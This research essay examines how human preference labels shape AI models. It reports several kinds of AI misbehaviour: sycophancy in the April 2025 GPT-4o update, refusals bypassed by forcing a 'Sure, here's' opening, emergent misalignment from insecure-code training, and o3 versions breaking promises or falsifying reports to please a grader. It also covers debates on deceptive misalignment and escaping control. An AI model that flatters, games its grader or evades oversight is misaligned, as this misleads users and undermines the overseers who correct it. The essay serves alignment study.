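On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, and the answer that beat the refusal often contained unsafe material. By contrast, among Anthropic's workers, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chances by 14 points, as did expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. InstructGPT tended to hedge, but Movva and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on Anthropic's data makes models overconfident.

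Some preferences came from the choice of prompts more than from anyone's values. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability did 34 points worse. The topic was usually irrelevant to the question, and hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could learn to give such answers lower scores even when sustainability is relevant.

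Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the changed data picked it 46.2% of the time, and its other scores were about the same. Reversing those labels, which added at most 1,000 bits of information, turned a strong preference against refusing into a moderate preference for it. They tested only the reward model, so the result doesn't show how much an assistant would have changed.

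Other analyses of the same datasets mostly agree on style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people favored wordier answers over more concise ones in MultiPref, PRISM and arena data. Politeness helped in the first two but made almost no difference in the arena. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), however, lists concision among the qualities Chatbot Arena's visitors favored most, along with clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. Both may be right, since people can dislike rambling and still pick the answer that covers more.

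People's stated priorities are a poor guide to these details. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what PRISM's participants said they wanted with what they later rewarded. Their priorities matched how they rated the qualities of answers, but on average had almost no relation to features measured in the text itself. However, participants who made specific requests about length tended to reward answers that met them.

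### Lists, jargon and flattery

Labels that favor a feature may understate how much people prefer it, so they don't prove that a reward model exaggerates that preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for exaggeration with length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to make pairs that differed only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and so did four reward models trained on a collection of preference data from Skywork, not all of which people had labeled.

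When only one of two answers in the training data contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. In the new pairs, the reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The training data had understated how much people like lists, probably because its answers also differed in other ways.

Jargon is a better example. Answers with jargon won only 54.4% of the time in the training data, and people liked jargon even less when nothing else differed. Yet the reward models scored it so highly that they ranked more than half of the pairs differently from the majority of people. Perhaps the experts whose answers won had also used more technical words, and the reward models learned to associate those words with quality. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had extra jargon, disagreement with people fell by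 17 points and the models' general accuracy hardly changed.

The results for flattery were less expected. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but commercial assistants acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose them 75–85% of the time. If people are indifferent to flattery on average, as in this test, labels from ordinary contractors would not produce much of it. But Movva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that preference training can make models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. The setting may matter, because participants in Bharadwaj's test were reading praise for somebody else's opinion.

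### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of ChatGPT, by contrast, judge the answers they receive. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

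According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

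This is the best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed assistant for the worse, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory, added more recent data, and included other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so their results can't be used to identify which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

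The checks that OpenAI did run had a related weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users. If people tend to rate flattery highly, a trial that relies on their approval has the same bias and can't catch a problem which that kind of approval caused.

### What feedback did not change

InstructGPT was more polite than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues found it no less biased. They measured bias by checking whether the model assigned different probabilities to paired sentences that differ in the group they mention. By this measure, asking InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports a similar finding about other models. After RLHF, their text about every group was warmer, but the differences between groups resembled those in the underlying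 models.

Knowledge also changed little. Djuhera and colleagues measured two SFT models before and after preference optimization. With the best of five datasets, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 62.3% to 63.5%. Its score for following checkable instructions rose much more, from 72.5% to 80.4%, and its score on a set of hard math problems rose from 12.1% to 22.7%, so preference data can affect more than style. But AI models supplied many of the labels in these datasets, so this isn't clear evidence about human feedback. HelpSteer, which people labeled, raised the average across all the tests by less than half a point, but it was also a small dataset.

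Reinforcement learning could damage abilities unrelated to the labels. It made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English, and OpenAI had to mix pretraining text back into training to undo most of the harm.

The evidence is strongest for length, because Singhal and colleagues changed the preference data and the length of the assistant's answers changed with it. For jargon and refusals, similar changes to the data have altered reward models, which is less direct evidence about assistants. Human evaluations link feedback to willingness to follow instructions, though demonstrations also contributed. The evidence for format and a polite tone comes mainly from labelers' choices, and the evidence for flattery comes mainly from one update with several causes. None of these experiments shows that human labels gave an assistant new knowledge or removed its biases.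 The *Value Drifts* experiments showed that labels can also set an assistant's political opinions when the compared answers differ in opinion.

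## What the small amount of data is taken to imply about AI risk

If human labels determined only part of how the first assistants behaved, much of the rest came from pretraining and chance. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring, because a model trained on a huge amount of human text has presumably learned what people value. Others find it alarming, because nobody chose the behavior that the labels didn't determine.

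### The case for optimism

Much of the debate concerns a claim by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that capabilities generalize better than alignment. He expects that when an AI becomes able to handle situations far outside its training, its skills will carry over but its good behavior will fail.

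The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already made a similar case in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied that the risk of an AI takeover is much higher. Combined, the optimists' arguments go roughly like this:

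1. People constantly discuss what is good and bad, so a model learns human values from its pretraining text, mostly "for free".
2. Judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a model's judgment should hold up in new situations at least as well as its skills do.
3. Training can easily connect those values to a model's decisions, so a model will become well behaved before it becomes dangerous.
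4. Training would dismantle any secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network behind it could do something more useful.

None of this depends on counting labels, but it would explain why so few were enough.

There is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model common moral judgments. Anthropic's 2021 base models often avoided harm when prompted only with sample polite conversations, and the base model that judged harmlessness for Constitutional AI had no training on human preferences. But people disagree about values, and base models differ too, as the reward models that favored "Freedom" or "Love" showed. Millidge accepts that choosing which values to give an AI remains a large unsolved problem.

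Millidge gives several reasons to think that judging is easier than doing. A reward model is often a small addition to a language model. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, far more people can criticize a result than achieve it, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. An uncertain judge can also be cautious and assume that anything unfamiliar is bad.

The small size of the addition is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the information in a reward model comes from pretraining. The comparison with proofs is also imperfect, because a proof checker follows fixed rules, while Anthropic's workers often rewarded web links that didn't work. Assuming the worst helps only if the reward model is uncertain when it should be, and Singhal and colleagues found reward models that were confidently wrong, usually in favor of the longer answer. Millidge concedes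 that a model trained directly against a reward model without constraints could find and exploit such mistakes.

The most disputed claim is that values are easy to connect to decisions. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares objected that Belrose and Pope had confused knowing with caring, since an advanced AI will obviously be able to work out what people want but won't care by default. Pope replied that this missed the point, which was whether training produces alignment before dangerous capabilities. Pope argued that if human values are among the easiest features to learn and to base decisions on, a model will be aligned well before it can destroy civilization.

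Experiments on preference data support only part of Pope's reply. Training does learn easy features first, but those features aren't always values. The reward models trained on forum votes learned early on to prefer longer answers. Pleasing whoever grades the answer may be another easy feature, and in ordinary training data it is hard to distinguish from helping the user.

The argument about secret plans relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its results. Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would break up the circuitry behind a murder plot and reuse it to improve those results. This is plausible for an elaborate plot that takes up much of a network, but less convincing for a disposition that takes up little space and never affects an answer during training, since removing it would barely improve the results. Byrnes points out that people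 can hold a secret desire for years, but suspects that this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent.

Preference training could accidentally make a model deceptive even though the labels carry little information. InstructGPT's rankings could hardly have contained a detailed scheme for deceiving people, but pretraining text is full of such schemes, and selecting one that a model has already learned could take very few bits.

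### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, give a detailed account of training as selection in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a base model to imitate a huge range of characters, because it has to model the people in a novel or a forum argument to predict the next words, and that later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Each training example works as evidence about that character, so training on a certain answer to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

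In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule. For two possible characters, A and B,

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × the product, over all examples, of P(answer given A) / P(answer given B).

If character A is twice as likely as character B to give each answer in the training data, ten examples multiply the odds in favor of A by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits. If assistants work at all like this, InstructGPT's rankings could easily have picked out a helpful character.

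No number of labels can change the odds between A and B if both would have given the same answers to every training request. Each ratio in the formula is then 1, so the odds stay where pretraining left them. For example, A might be an assistant that is honest with everyone, and B one that is honest only when someone could be checking.

Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes too far. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude prefers and one that it avoids. A model that only predicted text should treat the coin as fair, and the base model typically did. The finished assistant continued the message with the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, so training had evidently changed how it continues a user's text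 as well as how it writes the Assistant's.

The general idea has better support. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful, professional human characters fall near the Assistant's end, and the same direction exists in the base models. If pretraining already produces a character close to what developers want, a few labels may well be enough to select it. But researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model reuses from pretraining than what it learns later, which would make selection seem to explain more than it does.

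Marks and colleagues draw some hope from their account because, if it is right, dangerous behavior should come from familiar human traits, such as ambition or resentment, which developers know how to look for. But pretraining text also contains many stories about AIs that turn on people. When the researchers wrote the start of a thought for Claude Opus 4 about keeping a goal secret, the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

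### A character nobody finished writing

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) has a similar picture of assistants, and so worries in *the void* that developers left the character mostly undefined. A base model can imitate a doctor or a pirate because its training text contains many of them, but the first assistant had no real predecessors. Telling the model that the character is a language model does little to define it, because the model then has to predict something like itself. A later essay, *LLMs roleplay characters*, criticizes companies other than Anthropic for specifying a manner (cheerful, friendly, helpful) and leaving the base model to work out what kind of person acts like that.

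Together with Soares's objection, this gives a worried argument from the same facts:

1. The training data shows how the assistant should answer certain requests, but contains little about who it is or how it should act elsewhere.
2. Many different characters would have given the same answers, including some that would behave badly in other situations.
3. Pretraining and chance therefore decide which of these characters the assistant becomes.
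4. Good behavior where people looked is not a reliable guide to behavior where they didn't.

The data clearly left a lot open. Few of InstructGPT's ranked prompts asked for a moral judgment, and reward models trained on identical labels often rated new answers differently. But rating ordinary answers differently is very different from hiding bad intentions. The more serious possibility comes from a comment on *the void*, which says that some of the characters consistent with training are deceptively misaligned, meaning they behave well to hide other goals.

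But counting the possible characters doesn't establish how likely each one is. In the formula above, the starting odds matter as much as the evidence. In human writing, someone who answers thousands of questions kindly is usually kind, and perfectly disciplined impostors are rare. The worried argument establishes that the labels can't rule out an impostor, but concluding that we should expect one requires a further premise about what pretraining makes likely.

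Researchers have begun to test how much pretraining text about AI affects an assistant's behavior. According to Marks and colleagues, a 2026 study by Tice and others found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of harmful AIs made it behave worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for one model, documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected behavior on tests similar to those documents, but the difference faded on more realistic chat and agent tests. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he basically agreed with nostalgebraist but doubted that public discussion of future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. OpenAI's result is consistent with that doubt, although other parts of the pretraining text could still matter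 a great deal.

Pessimists also give a reason why good behavior in particular might not carry over to new situations. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favors simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps "acting aligned". Training has many chances to correct a wrong belief about how the world works, because such a belief leads to failures in many settings, but a wrong goal may cause no failures until an unusual situation comes up. Soares compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people invented birth control once they could. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution and gradient descent work too differently to predict the results of one from the other. The point about goals doesn't depend on the analogy, but it shows only that training may fail to correct a bad goal, not that there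 was a bad goal to begin with.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training is one case where behavior is good only in the situations people checked. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training of the Llama 2 and Gemma assistants often mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. An assistant may therefore comply with a dangerous request if someone forces its answer to begin with "Sure, here's". Persona selection would predict this, since the opening is evidence that the Assistant is complying.

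This supports the worried reading, because the training had apparently taught the model to start a refusal more than to avoid giving dangerous help. Later work suggests that training can go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where standard training usually has a weak effect, the measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The depth of training therefore depends on how developers use their labels as well as how many they have.

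*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models retain information about whether an answer is harmful even while writing it. Partway through a harmful answer, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. That activity made harmful answers easy to distinguish from harmless ones, increasingly so as the answer went on. Optimists can point out that this information was present throughout, so developers only need to make use of it. Soares could reply that the model continued the harmful answer despite having the information.

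### What insecure code did to an assistant

The clearest test of character selection came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained language models on a few thousand examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The models then sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

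Nothing in the examples mentioned world domination, so the training can't have taught the models that idea directly. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the examples made a malicious Assistant more likely. In another case, training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. The same reasoning explains this, because old bird names are evidence that the speaker lives in the 19th century.

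Two further findings fit this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI examined GPT-4o after similar training and found that they could strengthen or weaken much of the bad behavior by adjusting an internal "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. In other experiments, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. The answers were essentially the same, but writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice.

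The OpenAI researchers also found that a small amount of training on good answers could reverse the change. This is reassuring for a developer who notices the problem, and it strongly supports the idea that a little data can select a decent assistant. But a little data can also select a different one, so a company that adapts an assistant for a narrow purpose could change its character without intending to, and small flaws in the training examples might have disproportionate effects. A repaired model might also give good answers on every test and still differ from the original in situations nobody tested, since testing can't cover them all.

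These experiments are only indirect evidence about InstructGPT. Their training examples were demonstrations, not comparisons, and all fit the same kind of character, whereas InstructGPT's labels came from many contractors and would have partly canceled out. The models in the experiments had also already been trained as assistants, which may have made some of the characters easier to produce.

### How good the default has to be

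The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Soares says it was never in dispute that AI will be able to work out what humans want. Byrnes, although much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, thinks that most of a language model's behavioral tendencies come from pretraining and that RLHF only adjusts them. Both sides can accept that small amounts of data have large effects. They disagree about how an assistant will behave by default in situations the human labels don't cover, and especially about how a far more capable one would.

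They also set different standards for that default. If people can notice a mistake and retrain the model, an assistant that is decent in nearly every situation is good enough, and more experience will improve it. Soares is mainly concerned with the first time an AI sees a real opportunity to escape human control, after which there may be no chance to retrain it. Good behavior in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how an AI would act in that case. Byrnes adds that someone may deliberately build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, even if a safer method exists, and that today's assistants behaving well by default would not solve this problem, however good their behavior.

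Researchers could test part of the disagreement by training many assistants on the same labels, starting from different pretraining runs, and comparing how they behave in situations very unlike the training data. If nearly all of them behaved well, that would be good evidence for the hopeful view that assistants behave well by default. If their behavior varied widely, the worry that good behavior depends on chance would look much stronger. Neither result would show what a model would do if it believed nobody could stop it.

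### When reinforcement learning does more of the work

All these arguments fit the assistants of 2022 to 2024 best, because those models stayed fairly close to their base models. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay if the most powerful future AI is trained in a meaningfully different way. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where an automatic grader can judge as many answers as a company can afford to generate. A shortage of human labels therefore no longer limits how much feedback a model receives.

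Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training could give models goals that don't belong to any character from pretraining. But they note that their account didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, even though such training grew substantially.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes satisfying the grader one of a model's goals. The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A model trying to help usually acts like one trying to get a high score, so they had to separate the two motives.

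They did this by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the copies wrote different code, the difference showed whose preference mattered more:

grader gap = how often a copy uses double quotes when the grader prefers them and leadership doesn't − how often it uses them when the preferences are swapped.

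A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the test with two other matters of coding style, and with users and a fictional European law in place of OpenAI's leadership. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late versions of o3. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

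In a more serious test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. This time, according to the invented documents, the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership always preferred the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
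|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before this extra training, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. They made it honest only when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

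The method passed a useful check on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one matter of style, that version's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the trend in o3 showed a clear rise on only some kinds of coding task, with mixed results on others, and it comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another.

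This result is a problem for Pope's claim that human values are the easiest thing for training to connect to decisions, since more training made the grader's wishes matter more. It is also a problem for the worried argument in *the void*, because training seems to have pushed the model toward this behavior rather than left a gap for chance to fill. More feedback of the same kind would presumably push it further. Persona selection could still be part of the explanation, since human writing includes many people who tell examiners what they want to hear.

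The released o3 did go through safety training, so these percentages don't describe how it behaves. Safety training might make a model value honesty for its own sake, or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty. The two outcomes would look the same as long as the model believes a grader is watching.
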